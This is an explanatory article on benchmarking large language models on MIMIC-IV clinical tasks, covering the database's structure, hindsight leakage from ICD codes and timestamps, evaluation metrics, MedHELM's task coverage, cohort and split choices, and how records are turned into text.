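# Benchmarking large language models on MIMIC-IV clinical tasks

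## The MIMIC-IV database and the parts of a benchmark

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write text in reply to text. Hospitals and developers want to know whether such models can do clinical work, such as reading a patient's record, naming the likely diagnosis or estimating the risk of death. A common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of cases and correct answers that lets anyone score any model in the same way. Many benchmarks that use real patients' data draw on MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of de-identified electronic health records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records include measurements, orders, drugs, codes and notes.

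MIMIC-IV is popular because it is open to researchers who complete training and sign an agreement, whereas privacy concerns keep most hospital records away from outside researchers. As a result, a good deal of the published evidence on language models in medicine reflects how one hospital takes measurements, writes notes and bills for care.

### What the database holds

The current version of MIMIC-IV, 3.1, dates from October 2024. It covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Of these, 223,452 were admitted to the hospital at least once, with 546,028 admissions in total. The other 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The database includes 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people.

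About 18% of the patients in MIMIC-IV were ever in intensive care, or about 29% of those admitted to the hospital. Papers often get this wrong. *Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Ben-Haddi and colleagues, 2025) describes "more than 250,000 patients admitted to intensive care". *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* gives a total of more than 40,000 patients and mentions intensive care as the source. The mistake is easy to make because the "IC" in the name stands for "intensive care", and probably also because the previous version, MIMIC-III, held only critical-care patients, a little over 40,000 of them (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, 2016). The difference matters when interpreting a benchmark score. Intensive-care patients are sicker than patients on the wards and staff measure them far more often, so a result on them may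 not carry over to the wards.

The records come in modules, which share patient identifiers. The hospital module contains laboratory results, cultures, orders, prescriptions, drug administrations, movements between wards and billing codes. The intensive-care module comes from a separate bedside system and adds infusions, fluid output, procedures and charted observations. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues published the emergency module as *MIMIC-IV-ED* (2023), with about 425,000 visits from 2011 to 2019. Its six tables cover arrival and departure, triage, vital signs, medicines taken at home, drugs dispensed and billed diagnoses. *MIMIC-IV*, a Brown University guide by Brown BCBI, reports that 203,016 of those visits led to a hospital admission. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a fourth module of free text, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries (the notes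 doctors write at the end of a stay) and 2,321,355 radiology reports.

The emergency and notes modules date from January 2023, before the admissions of 2020 to 2022 were added to the database in July 2024. At least about two in five admissions have no discharge summary. A benchmark that needs notes or triage data therefore covers fewer patients, from earlier years, than the full database.

The most serious gap is in the notes, which include only discharge summaries and radiology reports. There are no nursing notes or daily progress notes. Most importantly, as Zhu, Li and Mao point out in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), there is no note by the emergency physician from the time of arrival. That note would contain what the patient told the doctor, what the doctor found on examination and what the doctor first suspected, and a test of diagnosis should start from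 this information. The nearest substitutes are the short triage record and the history section of the discharge summary, whose author already knew how the hospital stay had turned out. Zhu and colleagues found that models score higher on the text of that history section. The emergency records also do not clearly document many interventions, even major ones such as placing a breathing tube in the windpipe.

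To protect privacy, the database's makers shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days, into the years 2100 to 2200. All of a patient's dates shift by the same amount, so the intervals between them stay the same, but two patients who both arrive in "2130" may have come years apart. A separate field gives the true period to within three years, which is precise enough to split the data by time. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, trained a risk model on stays from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on stays from 2020 to 2022. The database records deaths only up to one year after discharge.

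PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC-IV, requires users to obtain credentials, complete a course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement, which also limits what they may send to online models. In June 2026, PhysioNet (2026) warned of significant delays in reviewing applications. Since July 2025, it has also blocked certain datasets for users in China, Russia and several other countries to comply with a US Justice Department rule. In 2022, MIMIC-IV's developers withdrew 15,748 patients from the public release to serve as an internal test set.

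### One admission through the tables

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man comes to the emergency department in the shifted year 2156 with fever and pain under his right ribs. He has a bile duct infection that has not yet been diagnosed.

| Shifted time | Event | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 13:05 | He arrives; a nurse enters "abdominal pain, fever", his vital signs, pain 7 out of 10 and urgency level 2 | edstays, triage |
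| 13:50 | A nurse draws blood for tests and cultures | labevents, microbiologyevents |
| 14:45 | The laboratory releases a high lactate and a high bilirubin | labevents |
| 15:10 | Staff take an antibiotic from the dispensing machine | pyxis |
| 16:00 | A radiologist reports a widened bile duct on ultrasound | radiology |
| 17:30 | He becomes a hospital inpatient | admissions |
| 18:15 | He enters intensive care and starts a drug infusion to raise his blood pressure | icustays, inputevents |
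| 16 March | The blood culture's final result shows *E. coli* | microbiologyevents |
| 17 March | He moves to an ordinary ward | transfers |
| 21 March, 14:00 | He goes home | admissions |
| 23 March | A doctor completes and signs the discharge summary | discharge |
| After discharge | Coders assign the ICD codes | diagnoses_icd |

Anyone who builds a test case from this stay has to choose a cut-off time and exclude anything that became available later from the model's input. This is complicated by the timestamps, because laboratory results have two. According to MIMIC's *labevents* page, "charttime" is usually when staff took the sample and "storetime" is when the result became available to them. With a cut-off at 14:30, filtering by charttime lets in a lactate result that no doctor could have seen for another 15 minutes. The same mistake would let in the blood culture result two days early.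 Triage entries have no timestamp, so researchers use the time of arrival. The discharge summary was finalized nine days after 14 March, although it opens with the patient's complaint and reads as if someone wrote it that day.

International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes are the most misleading about timing. Hospitals assign them mainly for billing and statistics. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, trained staff choose the codes on discharge by reading the signed notes. The table has no time column, so the man's codes for bile-duct infection and sepsis apply to the whole admission, as if both conditions had been present and known at 13:05. Billing also partly determines the order of the codes. Sepsis, for example, must come second, after the infectious agent, according to the same page. Coders assign a separate set of up to nine codes to the emergency visit, also after the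 patient has left the department.

Hindsight leakage occurs when a model's input includes information that exists only because the outcome or diagnosis was already known. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained simple models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnostic codes from the same admission, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the models gave the higher risk to the one who died about 97% of the time. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Clinicians could not use such a model at the bedside, because the codes do not exist until the patient has left or died. Of 92 studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV to predict events within an admission, 37 used such codes as inputs.

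### The parts of a benchmark

MIMIC-IV has no questions or answer key, so anyone building a benchmark from it has to supply a task, a group of patients, an input, a right answer for each case, a model to test, a metric and something to compare the result with. For the invented patient, the task might be to predict whether he will die in hospital. The group might be all adults who entered through the emergency department, and the input might be everything available to staff within four hours of arrival. The right answer comes from a field that marks deaths in hospital. The metric might be one of those defined below, and the result might be compared with a standard severity score, an older statistical model or a panel of doctors.

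Each choice can change what the score means. Death is a plain fact, but a sepsis label probably comes from an ICD code assigned for billing, and coders can miss conditions or overstate them. Moving the cut-off from four hours to the day of discharge changes the task from predicting the outcome to reading it in the record. Two papers can therefore both report "mortality prediction on MIMIC-IV" even when their tasks share little beyond the hospital that supplied the data.

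The comparison is often undervalued, as a small example shows. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 admissions end in death and that a model raises an alarm for 100 of the 1,000.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No alarm | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 910 patients correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A model that never predicted the outcome would classify 950 correctly. Accuracy is close to useless when the outcome is rare, so researchers use other measures.

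Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30/100 = 0.30. Recall is the share of deaths that the model caught, 30/50 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.40 and stays low if either of the two is low. (With many labels, as in medical coding, researchers either pool all decisions, for micro-F1, or average over labels, for macro-F1.)

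All of these measures depend on the risk threshold at which the model raises an alarm. Two others, AUROC and AUPRC, cover every possible threshold, so they need a risk score for each patient. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. If the model above could answer only "alarm" or "no alarm", many pairs would tie, and its AUROC would be the average of its recall and the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm, which is (0.60 + 0.93)/2, or about 0.76. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Guessing yields roughly the share of patients who have the outcome, here 0.05.

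AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely for the same model. On intensive-care stays, the risk model that Yeh and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.829 and an AUPRC of 0.327, so it ranked patients well, but many of its alarms would have been false. The low AUPRC is mostly due to the rarity of the outcome. Of the 422,534 admissions that Ramadan and colleagues analysed, 2.0% ended in death. At that rate, the precision of a model with the same recall as the one in the table, and the same rate of false alarms among survivors, would fall from 0.30 to about 0.14, while its AUROC would stay the same. This is another reason to check whether a paper studied intensive-care patients or MIMIC-IV patients more broadly.

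A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. Halving every risk a model predicts ruins its calibration but doesn't change its AUROC or AUPRC. Calibration matters most when doctors act on the predicted risk itself rather than on how patients rank.

### Ways to use a model

Researchers can test language models on the same task in several ways. In zero-shot prompting, the tester gives the model instructions and the patient's record, with no labelled examples and no further training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task, often thousands of them. An encoder classifier is a smaller language model, such as BERT, that researchers fine-tune to score each label in a fixed list rather than to write text. Apart from any difference in skill, a fine-tuned model has an advantage over a zero-shot model because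 its training examples reflect how often patients in this hospital die and how the hospital's coders assign codes.

Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues compared these approaches on predicting death in intensive care, after turning each patient's tables into sentences. Six fine-tuned encoders reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88. With zero-shot prompting, Llama 2 scored 0.50, which is chance level, and Meditron, a related medical model, scored at most 0.61. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but how those scores arose is still instructive. Under one wording of the question, Llama 2 failed to answer yes or no for 69% of patients. The researchers counted every such failure as "no", which in that wording meant that the patient would die. The low score was therefore partly due to Llama 2's failure to follow the answer format. The encoders' scores were inflated because their input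 sentences opened with the patient's diagnoses, drawn from ICD codes, and BERT reached 0.87 from those diagnoses alone.

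## Choosing the tasks and checking what they cover

Many MIMIC-IV benchmarks reuse a task from earlier work on MIMIC-III. The most influential set comes from *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan et al., 2017; journal version 2019). It has four tasks, all on intensive-care patients: predicting death in hospital, predicting deterioration, predicting the remaining length of stay, and phenotyping. Phenotyping means identifying from the record which of 25 conditions a patient has.

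### Why the old tasks persist

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed these tasks for models that read sequences of numbers, such as heart rates over time, because they wanted to compare types of neural network. They found that networks that retain information from earlier measurements clearly beat simple linear models. *Attend and Diagnose* (2017), which tested another type of network on the same tasks, represents a patient at each time step as a list of 76 numbers. Language models, which came later, need the numbers turned into text first, as Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues did when they predicted death in intensive care.

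The tasks have stayed in use longer than those early models mainly because their labels take almost no work to produce. A short program can label in-hospital death by checking whether the date of death falls between admission and discharge, and remaining length of stay by subtracting one time from another. Deterioration is defined as death within the next 24 hours, so the program needs only the time of death. For phenotyping, it groups the ICD codes that the hospital's coders have already assigned. Because deterioration and length of stay give a new example for every hour of a stay, *Attend and Diagnose* had about 3.4 million examples for each, compared with 41,902 for phenotyping. Labeling the deterioration examples by hand, at one minute each, would take a clinician about 57,000 hours.

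Labels that are easy to produce can miss many relevant cases. For example, this definition of deterioration counts a patient who stops breathing and survives on a ventilator as stable throughout.

Familiarity is probably another reason these tasks are chosen. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled* (2020) still lists death, length of stay and phenotyping as the benchmark tasks for MIMIC-III, and anyone who reuses one of them can compare their results with years of earlier ones. Work that isn't recorded in a table, such as explaining a diagnosis to a patient's family, has neither advantage.

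### Benchmarks made for language models

Language models can read notes and write free text, so researchers have added tasks that the older models could not attempt. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) asks a model which diagnoses to record, which procedures to carry out, which laboratory tests to order and which drugs to prescribe for a MIMIC-IV patient. The right answers still come from the tables, with billing codes as a proxy for the diagnoses and clinicians' first orders after admission for the other three decisions.

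They had good reason to stop at the first orders, because later orders depend on the results of earlier ones, and the record contains results only for the tests the doctors ordered. If a model had chosen a different first scan, nobody knows what that scan would have shown. Even for the first orders, the label records what one team did, and another team might reasonably have ordered something else.

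Hager and colleagues built a narrower benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, with 2,400 patients who had one of four abdominal conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall). Three other MIMIC-IV benchmarks use discharge summaries. In MIMIC-IV Billing Code, the model has to give the ICD codes. In DischargeMe and MIMIC-BHC, it has to write a section of the summary that a doctor originally wrote, such as the "brief hospital course", a short account of the stay.

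| Benchmark | Task | Input | Source of the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues' test | Predict death in intensive care | Tables turned into sentences | Recorded deaths | Part of the database's 94,458 intensive-care stays |
| CLIBENCH, diagnoses | List the discharge diagnoses | Admission details taken from the discharge summary, test results, radiology findings, earlier diagnoses | Billing codes | More than 1,000 |
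| CLIBENCH, orders | Choose the first procedures, laboratory tests and drugs | Patient profile and admission details | First recorded orders | More than 1,000 |
| MIMIC-CDM | Diagnose one of four abdominal conditions | History, examination and test results | Recorded discharge diagnosis | 2,400 |
| MIMIC-IV Billing Code | Assign ICD-10 codes | Discharge summary | Billing codes | 1,000 as used in MedHELM |
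| DischargeMe | Write discharge instructions or the brief hospital course | Rest of the discharge summary, radiology report | The section the clinician wrote | 1,000 as used in MedHELM |
| MIMIC-BHC | Write the brief hospital course | Rest of the discharge summary | The section the clinician wrote | 1,000 as used in MedHELM |

In every row, the right answer is something hospital staff recorded for another purpose. None of these benchmarks relies on a panel of clinicians who reviewed each chart and agreed on an answer.

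### MedHELM's list of medical work

A benchmark's task coverage is the share of the kinds of work clinicians do that it tests, so judging coverage requires a list of that work. The most detailed list comes from MedHELM, a Stanford-led project that Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. It sorts medical work into five categories: supporting clinical decisions, writing clinical notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. These divide into 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. For example, clinical decision support includes the subcategory "Supporting diagnostic decisions", and one task in that subcategory is generating a list of possible diagnoses.

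The researchers began with tasks from a published review of language-model evaluations. With one clinician, they organized these into a list of 98 tasks in 21 subcategories. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who placed each subcategory in one of the five categories and rated how completely the list covered routine medical work. The clinicians' placements matched the researchers' 96.7% of the time, and they rated completeness 4.21 out of 5 on average. They also left 107 comments, which the researchers used to expand the list to its final size.

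This is decent evidence that the categories make sense to doctors, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. According to the preprint of the same work, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), 26 of the 29 clinicians were from Stanford. All 29 were physicians, although the list includes work that nurses, schedulers and billing specialists do. The list also gives every task the same weight, whether it fills two hours of a doctor's day or comes up once a month.

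Bedi, Cui and colleagues assembled 37 benchmarks to test models across the list: 12 for decision support, eight for patient communication, six each for note generation and research, and five for administration. They describe this as full coverage because each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark. But 15 have only one, and it sometimes doesn't closely match the subcategory. For example, "scheduling resources and staff" includes staff rotas, inventory and equipment, but its only benchmark is a yes-or-no question about whether a patient qualifies for hospice care, which doesn't require a model to schedule anything.

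### How models scored on the MIMIC tasks

Four of MedHELM's benchmarks use notes or reports from MIMIC. Three are the MIMIC-IV sets in the table. The fourth, MIMIC-RRS, uses MIMIC-III radiology reports, and the model has to write the radiologist's conclusion from the detailed findings. MedHELM tested nine models with zero-shot prompting and the same instructions for every model.

| Benchmark | How MedHELM scores it | Range across nine models |
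|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV Billing Code | F1 on the ICD-10 codes | 0.19–0.35 |
| DischargeMe | Ratings by three language models | 0.61–0.82 |
| MIMIC-BHC | Ratings by three language models | 0.65–0.77 |
| MIMIC-RRS (MIMIC-III) | Ratings by three language models | 0.76–0.90 |

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranges are a poor guide to current models. The gap between coding and writing is also hard to interpret because the scores measure different things. For coding, a model must pick the exact codes from many thousands. For writing, three language models rate each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and MedHELM rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Clarity makes up about a third of each writing score, and its average ratings were between 4.7 and 5.0, close to the maximum almost regardless of the medical content.

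The raters agreed only modestly with clinicians. Their agreement across 56 texts was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, about the same as the 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. None of those texts came from MIMIC. The closest match to the MIMIC writing tasks was a set of 31 clinical notes. On those, the raters' agreement with clinicians was only 0.31, and a simple count of overlapping words agreed with the clinicians better. All of these figures are very uncertain because there were so few texts.

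The coding score also affects one of MedHELM's main findings, that models are weakest at administration. DeepSeek R1, one of the two best models overall, averaged 0.61 in that category, compared with 0.70 for both decision support and research. Without the coding benchmark, its administration average would be about 0.69. Much of the apparent weakness comes from this one MIMIC-IV task, which has a strict metric, so it is little evidence of how well models handle scheduling or referrals.

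### What the MIMIC-IV benchmarks leave out

The next table groups the MIMIC-IV benchmarks listed earlier into MedHELM's categories. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from MedHELM's definitions; MedHELM's researchers made the others. The subcategory counts are also inferred.

| MedHELM category | MIMIC-IV benchmarks | Subcategories touched | Examples of work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Death in intensive care\*, CLIBENCH\*, MIMIC-CDM | 3 of 4 | Checking for drug interactions, predicting readiness for discharge |
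| Clinical note generation | DischargeMe, MIMIC-BHC | 1 of 4 | Daily progress notes, operation reports, nursing care plans |
| Patient communication and education | None | 0 of 5 | Answering patients' messages, explaining a disease, translating |
| Medical research assistance | None | 0 of 5 | Matching patients to trials, analysing trial data |
| Administration and workflow | MIMIC-IV Billing Code | 1 of 4 | Scheduling, referrals, letters to insurers |

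By this count, the benchmarks fall into five of the 22 subcategories, three of which belong to decision support. Some of the placements are debatable. DischargeMe includes instructions telling patients what to do at home. MedHELM classifies these as visit documentation, but they would fit just as well under "delivering personalized care instructions", which would raise the total to six. Tests in which a model turns a question into a database query would add a seventh, since MedHELM places its own query benchmark, EHRSQL, under research.

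Some of the gaps are due to the database. MIMIC-IV has no patient messages, recorded conversations, appointment books or staff rotas, and its public release lacks daily progress notes, so nobody can use it to build realistic tests of tasks that depend on these records. To cover these tasks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues had to use other sources. Fourteen of their benchmarks use private data, mostly from Stanford's hospital system, and outside researchers cannot inspect the cases.

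Other gaps are a matter of choice, because MIMIC-IV has data that could help fill them. It records every prescription, so someone could test whether models spot dangerous drug combinations, although a pharmacist would have to decide which ones mattered. It also records where patients went after discharge, such as home or a nursing facility. This would provide a ready-made label for a discharge-planning task, with the familiar drawback that the place a patient went may not have been the best one.

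### What researchers test and what clinicians want

The same imbalance extends well beyond MIMIC-IV. Bedi, Liu and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in healthcare. Their review supplied MedHELM's first list of tasks, and their team overlaps with MedHELM's. Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026) report in *Large language models in healthcare quality management* that only 5% of the studies used real patient data. Billing codes and prescriptions each made up 0.2% of the tasks, or about one study each. Nearly all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2% checked calibration.

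The review first appeared in October 2024, and the use of real data has probably grown since. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a later review of one specialty, found that 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) used real patient data. The two figures are not directly comparable because access to records varies by specialty.

Using real records does not by itself widen the choice of tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies, all using real health records. Of these, 122 (62.2%) tested decision support, 11 tested summarising and 10 tested communication with patients. The first two reviews mostly reflect the models of 2023 and 2024, but the concentration on a few tasks seems to have lasted. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large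 Language Models* covers 157 studies of systems that look up documents before they answer. Among those studies, 56.7% tested question answering and 44.6% tested decision support, with some testing both.

Blagec and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*, catalogued 450 datasets of clinical and biomedical text and compared their tasks with those that medical staff had said they wanted automated. Most of the wanted tasks had no benchmark, including routine documentation and the administration of patient data, which take up a great deal of staff time. The search predates current benchmarks, and DischargeMe and MIMIC-BHC now cover a small part of routine documentation.

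*Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors in China about where they wanted help and settled on 22 tasks, from before diagnosis to after treatment. Data for all of them was hard to find, so much of the material came from examination questions and an online medical encyclopedia. GPT-4 polished the answers and doctors checked them. The result covers far more of a doctor's work than any MIMIC-IV benchmark does, but its cases are much tidier than a real hospital record. MIMIC-IV benchmarks use real records, but can test only the tasks those records support.

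### The case for narrow benchmarks

The main advantage of building a benchmark around one task, rather than aiming for broad coverage, is that the right answer can be clear. Two researchers who disagree about whether a summary is "complete" will still agree on whether a patient died in hospital. Billing codes are less certain evidence of what was wrong with the patient, but everyone can score against the same list.

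Narrow tests with fixed answers are also cheap to repeat. Bedi, Cui and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 37 benchmarks cost at most $39. Using the three language models to rate its free-text responses cost another $766. When scoring costs almost nothing, researchers can afford to rerun a test with different wording, an earlier cut-off time or a new model to see whether the result depends on such details.

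A narrow benchmark can also include more cases per task, which makes it easier to detect small differences between models. According to the MedHELM preprint, the 1,000 cases in MIMIC-IV Billing Code are enough to detect a difference of about 0.015 between two models. MedHELM's benchmark for matching patients to trials has 86 cases and can reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more. A broad suite of small tests may therefore cover every kind of work without showing which of two models is better at any of them.

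Finally, errors are easier to trace with a narrow set of tasks. Because Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues asked only one question, they could see that Llama 2 often failed to answer yes or no. Ma and colleagues score diagnoses at several levels of detail, from 21 broad chapters of the ICD down to the full code. A model that finds the right chapter but the wrong code may have identified the illness and missed a detail about its cause or severity, whereas one that picks the wrong chapter has probably got the illness itself wrong. An average over 37 unrelated benchmarks would hide that difference.

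## Choosing patients, cut-off times and input text

Benchmark developers have to decide how to turn hospital records into cases. They choose which patients to include, how many admissions each patient can contribute, which patients' records a model can learn from, when to cut off the record given to the model, and how to present that record as text. Any of these choices can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

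### Which patients to include

Many intensive-care benchmarks follow Harutyunyan and colleagues in including only stays of at least 48 hours. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) applied this rule to the first intensive-care stays of 65,366 adults in MIMIC-IV and kept 31,142. Most of the excluded patients left intensive care early and survived, but 1,994 died there within 48 hours, and another 926 left within 48 hours and died later in the hospital. Of the patients they kept, 13.4% died, so the rule removed about 41% of all the deaths.

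Requiring a stay of at least 48 hours suits their model, which predicts at 48 hours, when doctors also know that the patient is still in intensive care. It would not suit a model that predicts at 24 hours, because nobody knows then who will still be there a day later. A 24-hour benchmark with this rule would leave out everyone who died on the second day, the patients a doctor would most want a warning about.

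Requiring complete data also changes the population. According to MIMIC's *The triage table*, 23,415 emergency visits have no recorded temperature and 6,987 have no urgency level. Staff may have rushed some of these patients straight to treatment. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) required a full set of vital signs. In its cohort of 10,000 patients, 12.1% died in the hospital and 45.1% went to intensive care within 24 hours. About half of the visits in MIMIC-IV lead to admission and about 2% of admissions end in death, so the death rate across all emergency visits should be closer to 1%. The selection must have favoured very sick patients, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform on ordinary emergency patients.

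Diagnosis benchmarks need further exclusions. For HINDAUDIT, an audit of hindsight in such benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues started with 264,058 emergency or urgent admissions whose discharge summaries had the sections they needed. They removed injuries, mental disorders, transfers and admissions after a procedure, since doctors often know these patients' diagnoses before they arrive. They then kept one admission per patient and the 50 most common diagnosis groups, with at most 600 cases in each. After a few more checks, 27,489 cases remained. The cap of 600 stops a model from scoring well by always guessing a common illness, but it also makes the mix of cases less like that of a real emergency department.

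### One admission or several

Admitted patients in MIMIC-IV average about 2.4 admissions each. If every admission is a case, frequently admitted patients count more in the score. A patient may also enter intensive care twice during one admission and then die, which would give two positive cases for one death if each stay were a case. To avoid this, *LLM4EHR* (2026) includes only the first intensive-care stay of each hospital admission.

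Uddin and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay. If that stay was shorter than 48 hours, they dropped the patient, even if a later stay was long enough. Using one stay per patient makes the cases independent of one another. However, a first stay usually comes with little earlier history in the database, so a benchmark made of first stays is a poor test of whether a model can use a patient's past.

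### Splitting by patient

Researchers who fine-tune a model train it on one part of the data and test it on another. If they assign admissions to the two parts at random, the same patient can end up in both. The model may then match a test admission to that patient's training data and repeat the answer from training.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, measured how much scores can be inflated when the same patients appear in development and test data. They audited a benchmark for predicting eight diagnoses, with 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 MIMIC patients. The original split was by X-ray, and 76.9% of the test images came from patients who were also in the development data. Models given only the record data had an F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall, of 0.930 on patients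 already in the development data and 0.322 on new patients. Labelling every new patient positive for all eight diagnoses would have scored 0.335.

They also built a lookup table that learned nothing about medicine. It searched the development data for an X-ray with exactly the same record values and copied its label. The table scored 0.717 on the full test set, compared with 0.737 for the best model.

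This case is extreme because all of a patient's X-rays were given the same record values and the diagnoses from a single admission, so the values almost identified the patient. As a result, only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission. If the values came from each admission, having the same patients in the training and test sets would leak less information. But chronic illnesses would still recur across admissions, so splitting by patient is still worthwhile, and it takes almost no extra work. Zero-shot models don't train on the data, so they mostly avoid the problem unless the tester uses the test patients to choose the wording of the prompt.

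A split by time is even harder, because hospitals change their equipment, treatments and coding. Uddin and colleagues trained a model on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on three groups of other patients, from 2008 to 2016, 2017 to 2019 and 2020 to 2022. Its AUROC stayed between 0.878 and 0.900 in all three groups.

### The observation window and the cut-off time

The observation window is the part of the record given to the model. It ends at the cut-off time, and the outcome must occur after that. For example, Solaiman and colleagues used information from the first hour after arrival to predict death in the hospital, while Uddin and colleagues used the first 48 hours of intensive care.

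Filtering by timestamp is not enough, because some fields without a timestamp summarise the whole stay. An earlier version of the model by Uddin and colleagues used the total length of the intensive-care stay as an input. Nobody knows that number until the stay ends, and long stays are associated with death. The researchers found the leak themselves, removed it and replaced all their results. Solaiman and colleagues list a flag for readmission within 30 days among their inputs. If it refers to a return after the visit in question, it reveals that the patient survived.

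ICD codes are the best-known example of this problem, and even trivial codes can leak information about the outcome. When Ramadan and colleagues predicted death from codes alone, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in one of their models. Staff probably document such an injury only when the patient has nothing worse, so the code would predict survival even though the injury doesn't protect anyone from dying. Flags for conditions "present on admission" don't solve the problem, because coders add them after assigning the codes. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe to use.

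Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the cut-off before choosing any inputs, and checking with clinicians that each input would have been available by then. They also want every paper to state briefly where each type of data came from and when it became available. Applying the cut-off to laboratory results in MIMIC-IV means filtering by storetime, not charttime.

### Turning tables into text

A language model needs the selected rows as text. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues used fixed sentence templates with slots for the patient's data. For the invented man with a bile duct infection, the result would look roughly like this:

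> The patient white male, 71 years old, covered by Medicare was diagnosed with Cholangitis; Sepsis. The chart events measured were: 98.214 for Heart Rate; 120.000 for Heart rate Alarm - High. The mean amounts of medications administered during the episode were: 3.125 of Norepinephrine. The procedures performed were: Arterial Line. The outputs collected were: Urine.

The text opens with the ICD diagnoses, and it also mixes facts about the patient with equipment settings. The second number is the level at which the heart monitor sounds an alarm, and the example printed by Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues also includes an alarm level. The numbers have no units. Most importantly, each number is an average over the whole window. A heart rate that falls steadily from 120 to 80 and one that rises steadily from 80 to 120 both become 100, although the first patient is probably recovering and the second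 is probably getting worse.

The question in the prompt also has to match the label. The researchers asked in one prompt whether the patient was dead and in another whether the patient would survive the next 24 hours, but they scored both against the same recorded deaths. A model could answer the second question correctly and still be marked wrong if the patient died a week later.

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, kept the events in order up to the prediction time and wrote each one as a short description with its value and the time since the previous event. They then fine-tuned models on this text and removed one component at a time. Removing the numerical values lowered AUROC on all four tasks, while removing the elapsed times made little difference as long as the events stayed in order. Replacing the descriptions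 with bare codes lowered the same model's AUROC for predicting death in intensive care from 0.887 to 0.772.

The input format can also favour one model over another. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compares five formats on MIMIC-III data. Open-source models did better with JSON, which uses labelled fields, while smaller models did well with narrative sentences. A benchmark that uses only one format therefore partly measures how well each model handles that format.

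### What shortening removes

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("spirometry" can take three). A single intensive-care stay can run to more than 64,000 tokens, so most benchmarks shorten the record. The shortening method determines which information the model receives.

Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues cut the text for their fine-tuned models after 512 tokens, which is less than a page. This kept the diagnoses, which came first, but often removed drugs, procedures and outputs. Adding these three barely changed the scores when the researchers tested which parts of the record mattered. That is weak evidence that drugs and procedures are uninformative, since in many cases the model did not receive them.

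Gupta and colleagues limited the input to 16,000 tokens and kept the most recent events. For a stay of 64,000 tokens, this would discard the first three-quarters, including the patient's condition on arrival. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which keeps the 20 most recent prescriptions and 25 laboratory tests, with abnormal results first. The average case is 1,139 characters, or roughly 200 words. Putting abnormal results first is sensible, but normal results can matter just as much, as when a normal troponin gives reason to doubt a heart attack.

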